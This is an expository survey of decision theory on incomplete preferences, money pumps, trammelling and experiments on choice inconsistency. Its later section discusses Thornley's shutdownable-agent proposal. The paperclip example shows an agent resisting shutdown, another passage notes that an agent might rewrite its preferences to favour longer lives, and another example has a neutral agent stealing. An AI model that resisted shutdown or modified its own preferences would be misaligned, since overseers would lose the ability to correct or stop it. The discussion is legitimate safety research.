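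| Resolute | Picks a plan and sticks to it | Invulnerable by construction | Invulnerable by construction |

The restriction on naive agents excludes cases such as one in which a reliable predictor decides what to offer by forecasting the agent's later choice. For sophisticated agents, working backwards is undefined when the agent cannot rank two later options, so Petersen has the agent solve the problem once for each possible later choice and then compare the solutions. Under plain Strong Maximality, the agent can still end up with a dominated outcome, because it compares options locally and overlooks those in other branches. Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents such outcomes.

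The result for myopic agents seems to contradict Gustafsson's forcing pump because Petersen and Gustafsson mean different things by "forcing". Petersen calls a pump forcing only if the agent's preferences compel each step. Gustafsson's four-offer scheme also relies on the precautionary principle, which the myopic agent does not follow.

The theorems assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it knows which choices and chance events it may face. An agent without this knowledge can regret its choices, even if its preferences are complete. Petersen also proves limits on how far the rule could fill gaps in an agent's preferences in practice, which is relevant to whether the gaps would last.

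To cover gambles, Petersen must also assume that the agent's attitudes correspond to a set of utility functions. Each function values a gamble by its expected utility, and the agent prefers one gamble to another when every function values the first more highly. This is a natural way to model someone who is undecided between several ways of weighing pay against fulfilment, but it assumes answers to some disputed questions about gambles.

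### Opaque sweetening

The philosopher Caspar Hare described the best-known of these disputes in 2010. The person torn between law and music chooses among gambles decided by a coin flip.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Law | Music |
| Flipped | Music | Law |
| Sweetened | Music with $100 more | Law with $100 more |

The sweetened gamble gives the person the same chance of each career as the plain one, always with more money. They should therefore prefer it according to stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of getting outcomes it likes better. But if the coin lands heads, they will compare law with music plus $100, and if it lands tails, they will compare music with law plus $100. They have no preference in either case. Since they know this before the coin is tossed, it seems they need not prefer the sweetened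 gamble now. Hare called such cases opaque sweetening, because the person cannot see which sweetened outcome they will get.

Francis and Gustafsson argue for the sweetened gamble. They first reply to the idea that people should defer to their better-informed selves. Suppose one ticket pays a bonus if a coin lands heads, and another pays the same bonus if it lands tails. After the toss, a person will certainly prefer one of the tickets, but before it they should be indifferent. So being sure to have an attitude later doesn't always mean one should have it now.

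Their positive argument compares the plain gamble with the flipped one. It adds a third career that is worse than law and music in every way, and a draw with three equally likely outcomes. The first gamble is (law, music, bad). Swapping law and the bad career between two equally likely outcomes should make no difference, because the two are easy to compare. This gives (bad, music, law). Swapping music and the bad career gives (music, bad, law), and swapping law and the bad career again gives (music, law, bad). If indifference is transitive, the first and last gambles are equally good. Both give the bad career on the third outcome, so that outcome can be ignored, and the person should be indifferent between the plain and flipped gambles. The sweetened gamble beats the flipped one on heads and on tails, so it must also beat the plain one.

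Someone who resists this conclusion may be vulnerable after all. Suppose they are indifferent between the plain and flipped gambles but have a gap between the plain and sweetened ones. Their preferences allow them to swap the sweetened gamble for the plain one, and then that for the flipped one. They end up with $100 less whichever way the coin lands. This pump is non-forcing, and Thornley's rule blocks it because the flipped gamble is worse than the sweetened one they gave up.

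A more serious danger comes from the harmless-sounding principle that one should prefer a gamble to another if it is better in some state and worse in none. Francis and Gustafsson show that a person with gaps who follows this principle has cyclic preferences. Let A+ be the law job with $100 more, and suppose the person also has a gap between A+ and B. Each gamble below lists its outcomes in three equally likely states.

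- G1: A+, B, A
- G2: A, A+, B
- G3: B, A, A+

G1 is better than G2 in the first state, G2 is better than G3 in the second, and G3 is better than G1 in the third. Every other comparison is a gap. A person who followed the principle would prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, so forcing pumps would work on them. Agents that rank gambles by a set of utility functions avoid this because every function gives the three gambles the same expected utility. These agents also prefer the sweetened gamble in Hare's case.

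### Marbles and matchsticks

Taking that side has a drawback, which Lederman illustrates in *Of marbles and matchsticks* with a collector called Mira. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, the same is true of matchsticks, and she is risk-neutral. But she has a preferential gap between keeping what she owns and making a trade that gives her four of one kind for two of the other.

Someone now offers Mira a coin toss, which Lederman calls the Hard Game. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. On tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which is a reason to play. But she prefers neither outcome to what she already has, so it is odd for her to want the gamble. This objection rests on negative dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of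 the first to some possible outcome of the second.

Lederman shows that weaker assumptions also lead Mira to play. The argument uses two games with a fair four-sided die, where (4, −2) means four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles.

| Die | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) |

In the original game, the two matchstick results cancel out, as do the two marble results, so Mira should be indifferent between playing and keeping what she has. The improved game is better in two cases and the same in the others, so she should prefer it to what she has. In that game, rolls of 2 and 3 both give her four marbles, with an average loss of two matchsticks. Rolls of 1 and 4 both give her four matchsticks, with an average loss of two marbles. Those averages are the prizes of the Hard Game, so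 she should value the improved game and the Hard Game equally and prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

The argument assumes independence and that Mira values a gamble at its average when only one kind of object is at stake. If both assumptions are right, negative dominance is false for anyone with preference gaps like hers. Hare's puzzle, unlike Mira's, depends on which prize goes with which side of the coin, so a solution to Hare's puzzle might not solve Mira's.

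Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance. They describe a worker choosing between a job with $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and an even chance of either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The worker cares about pay and holiday, and the gamble averages less of both, at $150,000 and 30 days. The worker can therefore sensibly prefer the certain job to the gamble, even without preferring it to either of the jobs the gamble could give.

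There is a similar argument for playing when the game is repeated. If Mira plays the Hard Game 100 times, she ends up with more marbles and more matchsticks as long as heads comes up between 34 and 66 times, which has a probability of over 99.9%. An agent that declined each game as it came, because it preferred neither prize, would miss an almost certain gain, even though no trader was trying to exploit it. An agent that knew about all 100 games could see this and plan to play. The case for playing a single game is less clear, and Lederman is not fully satisfied with any solution, including a new theory that gives up independence. The "nuclear option," as Lederman calls it, is to conclude that rational preferences have no gaps.

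In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears also use negative dominance, but combine it with a weak principle for choices that affect several people. Under this principle, a gamble is better if it clearly improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good. With modest further assumptions, this rules out many forms of incompleteness in what is better for a person or morally better. The argument depends on negative dominance, which the worker's choice of job puts in doubt.

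### What an agent would find in its gaps

Some philosophers would say that even an agent that loses money because of a gap in its preferences has done nothing wrong. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* defends this view by showing that three attractive principles conflict. The first is that knowingly ending up with a worse outcome than necessary is less rational than avoiding it. The second is that a sequence of choices is only as rational as the choices in it. The third is that how rational a choice is depends only on the options now available.

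Suppose two people must each choose between the ordinary law job and the ordinary music job. The first earlier picked music over law with a bonus, and the second picked law over music with a bonus. To avoid a needless loss, the first must now choose music and the second must choose law. But they face the same options, so under the third principle, what they ought to do can't differ. The paper gives up the ban on needless losses. It compares the two moments of choice to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still do worse together than they might have. Requiring an agent to consider options it no longer has would be like requiring someone to finish a canal because they have already dug half of it.

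The paper allows an agent to use lost options to break ties, and objects only to requiring this. Thornley's prediction depends only on this being permissible. An agent that dislikes losing $100 can adopt the rule because it prevents that loss, whether or not rationality requires it.

When a reflective agent with gaps in its preferences examines choices with known outcomes, it finds some losing sequences that its preferences permit but don't require. It can rule those sequences out by remembering what it has turned down, and still have no preference between law and music. If it has no such memory, or thinks it should ignore what it remembers, Gustafsson's argument gives it a reason to fill the gap. The agent also needs a principle for comparing gambles, and a poorly chosen one can turn harmless gaps into cycles. It can repair those cycles by adopting a better principle, without ever deciding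 which career it prefers.

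## Theory: whether an agent would complete its own preferences

An agent that keeps track of the options it has rejected can have preferential gaps without suffering sure losses. It might still fill the gaps if it expected to gain from it. Wentworth had earlier defended incomplete preferences as harmless, but the AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that an agent with gaps can profit from a kind of contract with itself. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) presents the argument through an example of two people who have to share a pizza.

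### A contract about toppings

John and David both like sausage best and plain cheese least. They disagree about the toppings in between, which have these utilities for them.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Two people hold one pizza and get a few random offers to replace it with another. Either of them can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too, but the pair has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. The pair represents a single agent that weighs its options in two ways and prefers one option to another only when both ways agree.

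John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, the vetoes block a route from mushroom to pepperoni that would benefit them both. Under the contract, each gives up one veto.

Whether John and David both gain depends on how often each kind of offer comes up. Suppose that without a contract they end up with mushroom 30% of the time, pepperoni 30% and anchovy 40%. If John gave up his veto, 10 percentage points would move from mushroom to anchovy. If David gave up his, 20 points would move from anchovy to pepperoni. With both vetoes gone, David would lose too much anchovy to benefit. So they toss a coin when they sign the contract, and David gives up his veto only if it lands heads.

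| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Heads: both give up a veto | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Tails: only John does | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Contract, before the toss | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Before the toss, the contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and shifts 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, so both parties expect to gain 0.1. The contract has to be binding because after tails John expects only 1.8, less than he would without a contract. A single agent could bind itself by rewriting its preferences before any offers arrive.

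### The general claim

Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to any agent that has finitely many options and accepts a swap only when it prefers the new option. Suppose the agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. It can add a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. The time it spends with C rises continuously with p and falls continuously with q. If setting both to 1 would give C more time than before, the agent keeps q at 1 and lowers p; if it would give C less, as with anchovy, the agent keeps p at 1 and lowers q. Some value of the lowered probability gives C exactly its original share, and the only change is that B gains time from A.

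An agent with no gap of this kind can be described by a utility function. Options belong in the same group when the agent has no preference between any of them, as with pepperoni and anchovy after the coin lands tails. For any two groups, the agent then ranks at least one option from the first against one from the second. If it didn't rank some other pair across those groups, it would have a gap, so it must rank every such pair, and in the same direction. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utilities. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent can keep gaining from new contracts until it maximises utility. The numbering covers only definite options, so independence and continuity need a separate argument.

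The argument does not determine which contract the agent will make. If David gave up the veto with 60% probability instead of 50%, John would expect 2.04 and David 2.18, and both would still do better than with no contract. The two sides have to bargain over the difference, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining can break down.

They list other problems too. If vegetarians nearby will swap sausage for mushroom, John and David should sometimes trade down to mushroom in order to trade up later. The contract would have to cover what each pizza is worth as a step towards another, and that value changes with time and new information. John and David might also disagree about which offers are likely, so that no coin is fair enough for both, although they could bet with each other or buy insurance. The oddest feature is that John and David ignore the future whenever they trade but think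 about it carefully when they sign. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the agent's preferences in advance.

### Short-sighted agents and larger worlds

Thornley's reply starts from that oddity. The loss comes from the short-sighted policy of trading only for something strictly better, which Thornley had already criticised. An agent that follows Thornley's choice rule and knows that a pepperoni offer is coming will accept the anchovy and get the gain without a contract. A short-sighted agent misses the gain but doesn't know this, so it has no reason to change. Thornley concludes that Wentworth and Lorell have shown how a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent, not that an agent would complete its own preferences.

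Even the designer may not benefit from completing the agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent will choose between A and B. Half the time, taking B would lead to an offer of a better A, and the other half, taking A would lead to an offer of a better B. Whichever preference the designer gives it, the agent misses an improvement half the time. If taking B led to the better offer 60% of the time, always choosing B would reduce the misses to 40%. To reduce them further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead could avoid the misses without completing its preferences.

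Wentworth answered that looking ahead is not enough, because the agent also has to know which trades it will be offered. When John and David consider swapping mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. Thornley's examples use small decision trees in which most trades have no chance of occurring, so the agent is indifferent to completing its preferences. In a larger world with many possible trades, Wentworth expects the agent to gain from completing them.

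Thornley treats the uncertain offer as a gamble. If the chance of a later pepperoni offer is above one half, both John and David do better on average by accepting the anchovy, so the pair accepts it. If the chance is a quarter, John expects 1.5 from accepting the anchovy and 2 from keeping the mushroom, while David still wants to accept. The pair then has a preferential gap between the mushroom and the gamble, and Thornley sees nothing wrong with either choice.

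Over many trades, however, always refusing gives John 1.9 and David 2.1 when both could have more. An agent that compared whole policies at the start could reject this policy and follow the coin-toss policy without changing its preferences. It would then make the same trades as a pair that had signed the contract.

Another participant in the discussion tried to show that an agent would pay for completion by letting it choose, before any swaps, whether to complete its preferences. Suppose the agent knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If it leaves its preferences alone, it accepts each swap it is offered half the time, so it ends up with mushroom 50% of the time, anchovy 25% and pepperoni 25%. With a suitable random completion, it would end up with anchovy 25% of the time and pepperoni 75%, which is worth a small fee. The participant later conceded that this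 argument doesn't work against Thornley's rule, under which an agent that knows both offers are coming never keeps the mushroom, but also suspected that an agent following the rule would be impossible to tell apart from one with complete preferences.

Thornley disagreed. An agent with gaps in its preferences could swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then refuse to swap A for an improved B. No agent with complete preferences would make all three choices, because the first two would mean that it liked A and B equally, so it would prefer the improved B to A.

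### Trammelling

Even so, an agent that follows the rule may gradually lose its freedom. Suppose someone with a gap between law and music turns down a law job with a bonus and takes a music job. If an ordinary law job comes up later, the rule forbids it, because it is worse than the one they rejected. They now act as though they preferred music to law. After enough such choices, they might act as though they had ranked everything. This is called trammelling, and Thornley accepts that it can happen, though perhaps only after a very long time.

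Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows what choices it may face. A mule might be unable to rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule could have set off the other way, so the prediction does not show a preference. Likewise, an agent that picks one of several acceptable plans and carries it out has not ranked the others lower. If it met the same options again, it might choose differently.

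The argument doesn't cover an agent that encounters choices it had never considered. Petersen proves that the agent's choices remain just as free if the new choices only involve options it already knew about. If they bring new options, trammelling can occur, but only up to a limit. The limit depends on how the options divide into classes, where the agent can rank any two options within a class but no two from different classes. However many decisions the agent makes, the best options in each class remain open to free choice, so there are always at least as many open options as classes.

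This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. With a thousand law jobs in one class and a thousand music jobs in another, it protects only the choice between the best law job and the best music job. It also requires that the options divide neatly into classes, which they often don't. Suppose someone cannot rank a law job against a music job. They would probably still prefer a law job that paid $10 million more to either one, so the better-paid job would belong in a class with both, even though those two cannot be ranked against each other. The classes work only if no improvement, however large, would lead the agent to prefer an option in one class to an option in another.

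In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Not knowing in advance which plan it will pick does little to help anyone who has to deal with the agent afterwards. Petersen replied that the range of acceptable plans still matters, because it shows which outcomes the agent is willing to exchange for one another, and so what it won't try to bring about.

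Both points can be right, because they concern different predictions. Knowing that an agent's preferences have gaps helps little when watching it carry out one plan, but assuming complete preferences would lead to wrong predictions about what a thousand copies will do, or what one agent will do in a situation it never planned for. Wentworth came to see the main question as whether gaps would persist in an agent's observable behaviour in a rich environment. Petersen thought the results on trammelling gave some reason for optimism, but did not yet have a definite answer for the kind of agent that Thornley wants to build.

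### Wanting to keep a gap

An agent may have no reason either to fill the gaps in its preferences or to protect them. Agents usually resist having a preference reversed, because they would then choose things they now like less. Thornley concedes that this reason does not apply to gaps. If an agent with a gap between law and music came to prefer law, it would choose law, and its present preferences do not count against that choice.

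Such a gap could disappear by accident, depending on how the agent breaks ties. If it tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, and gets ten free opportunities to fill the gap, the chance that it still has the gap at the end is 1 in 1,024. Once it prefers law, it would be unlikely to reopen the gap, because that would mean sometimes choosing music. An agent that instead left things as they were whenever it had no preference would keep the gap.

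Some gaps are different because the agent values having them. Joseph Raz, who devised the example of the two careers, argued that refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of having one. In one of his cases, a person takes a job that requires a month away from their spouse, but would be indignant if a stranger offered them the same money to spend the month apart. On this view, someone willing to weigh companionship against money would be unable to have that kind of relationship, though they wouldn't be misjudging its value. Filling the gap would therefore destroy something the person cares about, and no gain from better trades would make up for it.

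Ruth Chang has questioned whether such cases involve gaps. Someone who refuses to sell a friendship may be ranking it far above money. The person in the spouse case may likewise be able to rank the month apart, but object to being paid to stay away. Even if Raz has misdescribed friendship, though, an agent could care about its own attitudes in this way. The contract argument doesn't account for this, because John and David care only about the pizza.

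An agent could also object to the process of completion, either because it does not want to tamper with its own mind or because it distrusts the random draw that the contract requires. Thornley has considered training an agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but would not want to rely on this. A wish to keep options open is a weaker reason for a permanent gap. Someone who expects to learn more about law and music has a good reason to wait before ranking them, but the reason disappears once they have learned all they can. Even an agent with complete preferences would give something up to postpone a choice until it knew more.

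Whether any such endorsement lasts depends on how it compares with the agent's other preferences. Suppose completing its preferences would earn the agent an extra $50 a year, and it would give up the gap for $1,000. It should complete them if it expects to benefit for more than 20 years. If it has no preference between keeping the gap and getting the money, its preferences permit it to accept the money, and the gap can disappear in the same way as before. To be secure, the endorsement must be a strict preference for keeping the gap over anything the agent is likely to gain by filling it. Raz's friend could have such a preference without ranking friendship against money.

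Further reflection might also undermine an agent's reasons for endorsing a gap in its preferences. The agent might keep the gap because it believes neither option is better for anyone. If Tarsney and colleagues are right that many such gaps in value don't exist, this belief is often false. Their argument would have less force against someone who, like Raz's friend, kept the gap for the sake of a relationship.

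### A gap between shorter and longer lives

Thornley wants to use gaps to make AI systems that people can switch off. Under some standard assumptions, Thornley proved that an agent will try to stop people pressing its shutdown button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if they don't press it. An agent with complete preferences is neutral between two outcomes only if they are exactly tied, and the smallest improvement to either would break the tie. A gap survives such improvements. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. The agent would then not prefer a longer life to a shorter one, however good the longer life became.

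The version Thornley published in 2025 adds a principle about costs. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose a customer's flavour, a customer with no preference between the flavours on it would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths should not accept a cost to make one length more likely. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

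| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of life. For each length, resisting results in one fewer paperclip, so the agent allows shutdown. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die. Such a person could still make long-term investments, but wouldn't spend money trying to live longer.

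In realistic choices, every action leaves some chance of each length of life, and Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, the agent's preferences among these actions are complete. The gaps in its preferences between lives of different lengths still affect its behavior, by making it ignore its influence on when it is shut down. Filling other gaps would do no harm, but an agent that came to prefer longer lives could start resisting shutdown again. This is why the contract argument worried people who hoped to use incomplete preferences for safety.

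Thornley answers that resolute choice protects the agent from money pumps, so money pumps give it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. The principle about costs also supports this answer, since rewriting preferences takes resources. But these agents also violate independence, which could give them another reason to change their preferences. An example involves three gambles on how long the agent will operate and how much money it will make.

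- X: an 80% chance of a short life that earns $1, and a 20% chance of a long life that earns $6.
- Y: a 20% chance of a short life that earns $1, and an 80% chance of a long life that earns $5.
- Z: a long life that earns $1, for certain.

The agent prefers X to Y, because the short lives earn the same and X's long life earns more. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets Z or the original gamble. The average long life then earns about $1.83 in the mixture with X and $2.78 in the mixture with Y, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y. This reversal violates independence. Gustafsson has money pumps for such violations, and an agent that feared them might change its preferences to favour Y. Thornley concedes the danger but expects such an agent to make the change in the easiest way available, which people would probably notice easily. The safeguard would then depend partly on people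 watching for self-modification.

### What the gap costs

The agent's neutrality can also make it reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can work for $1 or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals, so its expected earnings are $100 from working and $3 from stealing. But the neutral agent compares the two options separately for each outcome, and stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it keeps running, so it steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

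In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls this kind of loss a safety tax, meaning performance given up for safety. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off if you keep the money. This argument fails because it ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thorstad illustrates the tax with a 2026 paper by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button could delay shutdown. They scored each agent on two measures:

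Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) · (expected coins in a life of length l) / (most coins possible in a life of length l)

Here Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l, and each sum runs over the possible lengths. Neutrality is highest when all lengths are equally likely. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad points out that an agent can have a perfect usefulness score and still collect few coins. If a short life yields at most 1 coin and a long one at most 100, an agent that picks each half the time can get a perfect score with an average of 50.5 coins, while one that always pressed the button would collect 100. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins available in the long life increases.

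This example probably overstates how the loss would arise in practice. The grid-world agent directly chooses how long it lives, whereas Thornley expects agents in the real world to face only choices that leave every length possible. Those agents would not pick lengths at random, but they would still not give up anything to avoid an early shutdown, even when their users wanted them to keep running.

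Thorstad also doubts that the gap is necessary. A dog that wants to eat something foul may still drop it when asked. Likewise, an agent could prefer to keep running but shut down on request, because it took the request as a sign that continuing would do harm or because it cared about people's wishes. Thornley intends the gap as a further safeguard in case training fails to give an agent such attitudes.

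The grid-world agent loses nothing by its own preferences when it collects 1 coin in a short life instead of 100 in a long one, so it has no reason to fill the gap in those preferences. Its users want the coins, so they do lose something. A developer who cared more about performance than about shutdown would be like the far-sighted designer in Thornley's reply to Wentworth and Lorell, and could remove the gap through training.

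## Experiments: people shown, or charged for, their own inconsistent choices

People are the only reflective agents whose repairs researchers have long studied in the laboratory. Some experimenters show people that their choices conflict and let them reconsider. Others use the conflict to take money from them and see whether it disappears. The experiments mainly test two premises of the argument for self-repair: that an agent can detect its own incoherence, and that it will respond by changing its preferences. In the classic case of such a change, which predates the experiments, a man revised his preferences after violating an axiom he had written himself.

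### Savage's numbered tickets

In May 1952, the statistician Leonard Savage presented axioms for expected utility theory at a symposium in Paris. During a lunch break, Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) retell the episode with the dollar amounts Savage later used in print.

- Situation 1: Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 has a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
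- Situation 2: Gamble 3 has an 11% chance of $500,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Gamble 4 has a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise pays nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. In the first choice, the chance of a much larger fortune doesn't seem worth even a small risk of ending up with nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are almost equal, so the gamble with the larger prize looks better.

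No utility function fits both preferences. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $2,500,000 a utility of 1, and $500,000 a utility of v. Preferring Gamble 1 requires v > 0.10 + 0.89v, so v must be more than 10/11, but preferring Gamble 4 requires 0.10 > 0.11v, so v must be less than 10/11.

Savage found this unsettling and looked at the choices in another way. He imagined drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

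| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If he drew a ticket from 12 to 100, his choice would make no difference in either situation. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, for which both situations offered the same choice between a certain $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original choices.

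Savage relied on what he called the sure-thing principle. If a person would prefer one gamble to another if they knew some event would happen, and would be indifferent if they knew it wouldn't, they should prefer that gamble without knowing, as long as the event is possible. The principle plays much the same role in Savage's theory as independence does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

### What reasoning can add and what it cannot remove

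Dietrich and colleagues examine Savage's change of mind using John Broome's account of reasoning, in which a person brings to mind attitudes they already have and forms a new one that seems to follow. Savage's argument fits this account well. He would rather have Gamble 3 if a ticket from 1 to 11 is drawn, and he doesn't mind which gamble he has if any other ticket is drawn. Since a ticket from 1 to 11 might be drawn, he forms an overall preference for Gamble 3.

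Savage now has a new preference for Gamble 3 over Gamble 4, but he may still have his old preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. This kind of reasoning cannot remove an attitude, so the old preference has to fade by itself. Savage described something similar when he examined three of his own preferences that formed a cycle. He found that "at least one of them is not a preference at all", or at least was no longer one.

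This limits what an agent can do by reasoning alone. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C can reason its way to preferring A to C. If it also prefers C to A, it cannot reason its way out of that preference, and must wait for it to fade or get rid of it some other way. Preferential gaps are also a problem, because on Broome's account reasoning has to start from attitudes, and a gap is the absence of one. Someone with no preference between law and music would need some further attitude to reason from, such as a belief about which career would suit them.

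Dietrich and colleagues also ask why the preference for Gamble 4 was the one that faded. They find no mistake in how Savage formed it, since Allais had told him every prize and probability. But the two descriptions draw attention to different comparisons. Someone who reads the percentages compares a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, which seems a trivial difference. Someone who looks at tickets 1 to 11 notices that only one of the gambles can leave them with nothing if one of those tickets is drawn. Savage approved of the ticket description, which matched the structure of his own theory. Another person might follow every step, notice the conflict, and lose the new preference instead. Or they might accept Savage's conclusion but go back to Gamble 4 when they next saw the percentages.

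The tickets also specify how the gambles' outcomes line up, which Allais's description left open. Suppose Gamble 3 wins on tickets 1 to 11 and Gamble 4 wins on tickets 91 to 100. The probabilities are the same as before, but the gambles now differ on 21 tickets and the parallel with the first situation disappears. Savage's axioms imply that this rearrangement makes no difference. A person who wants to avoid regret might disagree, because they care about what the same ticket would have won them under the other gamble. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* tests experimentally whether people are more or less likely to treat their violations as mistakes when they can easily see how the outcomes of different gambles line up.

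### Arguments for and against the axiom

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, was one of the first to try something like Savage's reflection on other people. As Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) explain in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, he gave people decisions in which they tend to violate the postulates, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. With this method, people may change their answers out of embarrassment, because an expert on decision making is telling them face to face that their choices conflict with a principle.

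In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put a version of Allais's questions to 29 people, and 59% answered as Savage first had, violating the sure-thing principle. These people then read an argument for the principle by a fictional Dr S, while the others read a defence of Allais's pattern by a fictional Dr A. When given a chance to reconsider, most people in both groups kept their answers. Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr S's. Dietrich and colleagues point out that the sample was too small for statistically significant results, and the choices were hypothetical.

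Economists at a German university later repeated the test online with 147 people, who each received a payment based on one of their choices. At first, 60 people violated the sure-thing principle. After they read the argument for it, 32 of them changed to answers that satisfied it. The other 87, who had satisfied the principle, read the argument on Allais's side, and 33 of them changed to answers that violated it. The number of people violating the principle went from 60 to 61.

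Before the arguments, people broke the principle in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. People who had started with the opposite pattern, for which nobody offers much of a defence, were more likely to accept the argument for the principle. This suggests that people give up an inconsistency more readily when they see no reason for it. It also shows that reflecting on a good argument for an incoherent pattern can lead people into incoherence.

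Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found more movement towards the axioms. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, showed them their inconsistencies, and let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck add that the students had answered the same problems in several different presentations, and that the experimenters explained the conflicts without stating any axiom. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with every axiom except one, which involved a counterfactual reference point (a comparison with what might have been). These students saw no argument for keeping an inconsistency, which may partly explain why the result differs from Slovic and Tversky's.

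### Choosing the rule first

When someone changes a choice after hearing about an axiom, it is hard to tell whether they accept the axiom in general or only in that case. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore first asked people which rules they wanted to follow, and then showed them the choices. Their main experiment had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who earned about $14 each for a session of about an hour.

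The experimenters presented six axioms as rules that subjects could adopt to make choices for them. For example, a subject who adopted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. A subject who rejected the rule would choose between A and C themselves. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so subjects had to judge each rule without knowing the prizes. The experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity gives C over A after a subject chooses A over B and B over C, which produces a cycle.

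About 85% of subjects adopted each real rule, and only about 10% adopted its opposite. Subjects then made 33 lottery choices, which the experimenters had picked because people often break the rules in them. Of the subjects who had adopted transitivity, 43% violated it at least once, as did 75% of those who had adopted independence. Subjects broke a rule 30% of the time if they had adopted it and 24% of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wanting to be coherent did not help them avoid incoherence or notice it. This casts some doubt on the premise that agents can detect their own inconsistencies, though an agent with better tools for inspecting itself might do better.

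In the last stage, the experimenters showed each subject the rule beside the choices that broke it. The subject could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way.

| Rule | Conflicts | Left inconsistent | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the same question the same way | 52 | 13 | 0 | 79 | 8 |
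| Removing an option you didn't choose changes nothing | 63 | 19 | 2 | 78 | 2 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17 | 5 | 66 | 12 |
| Replacing a part that two mixtures share changes nothing | 22 | 41 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Independence | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
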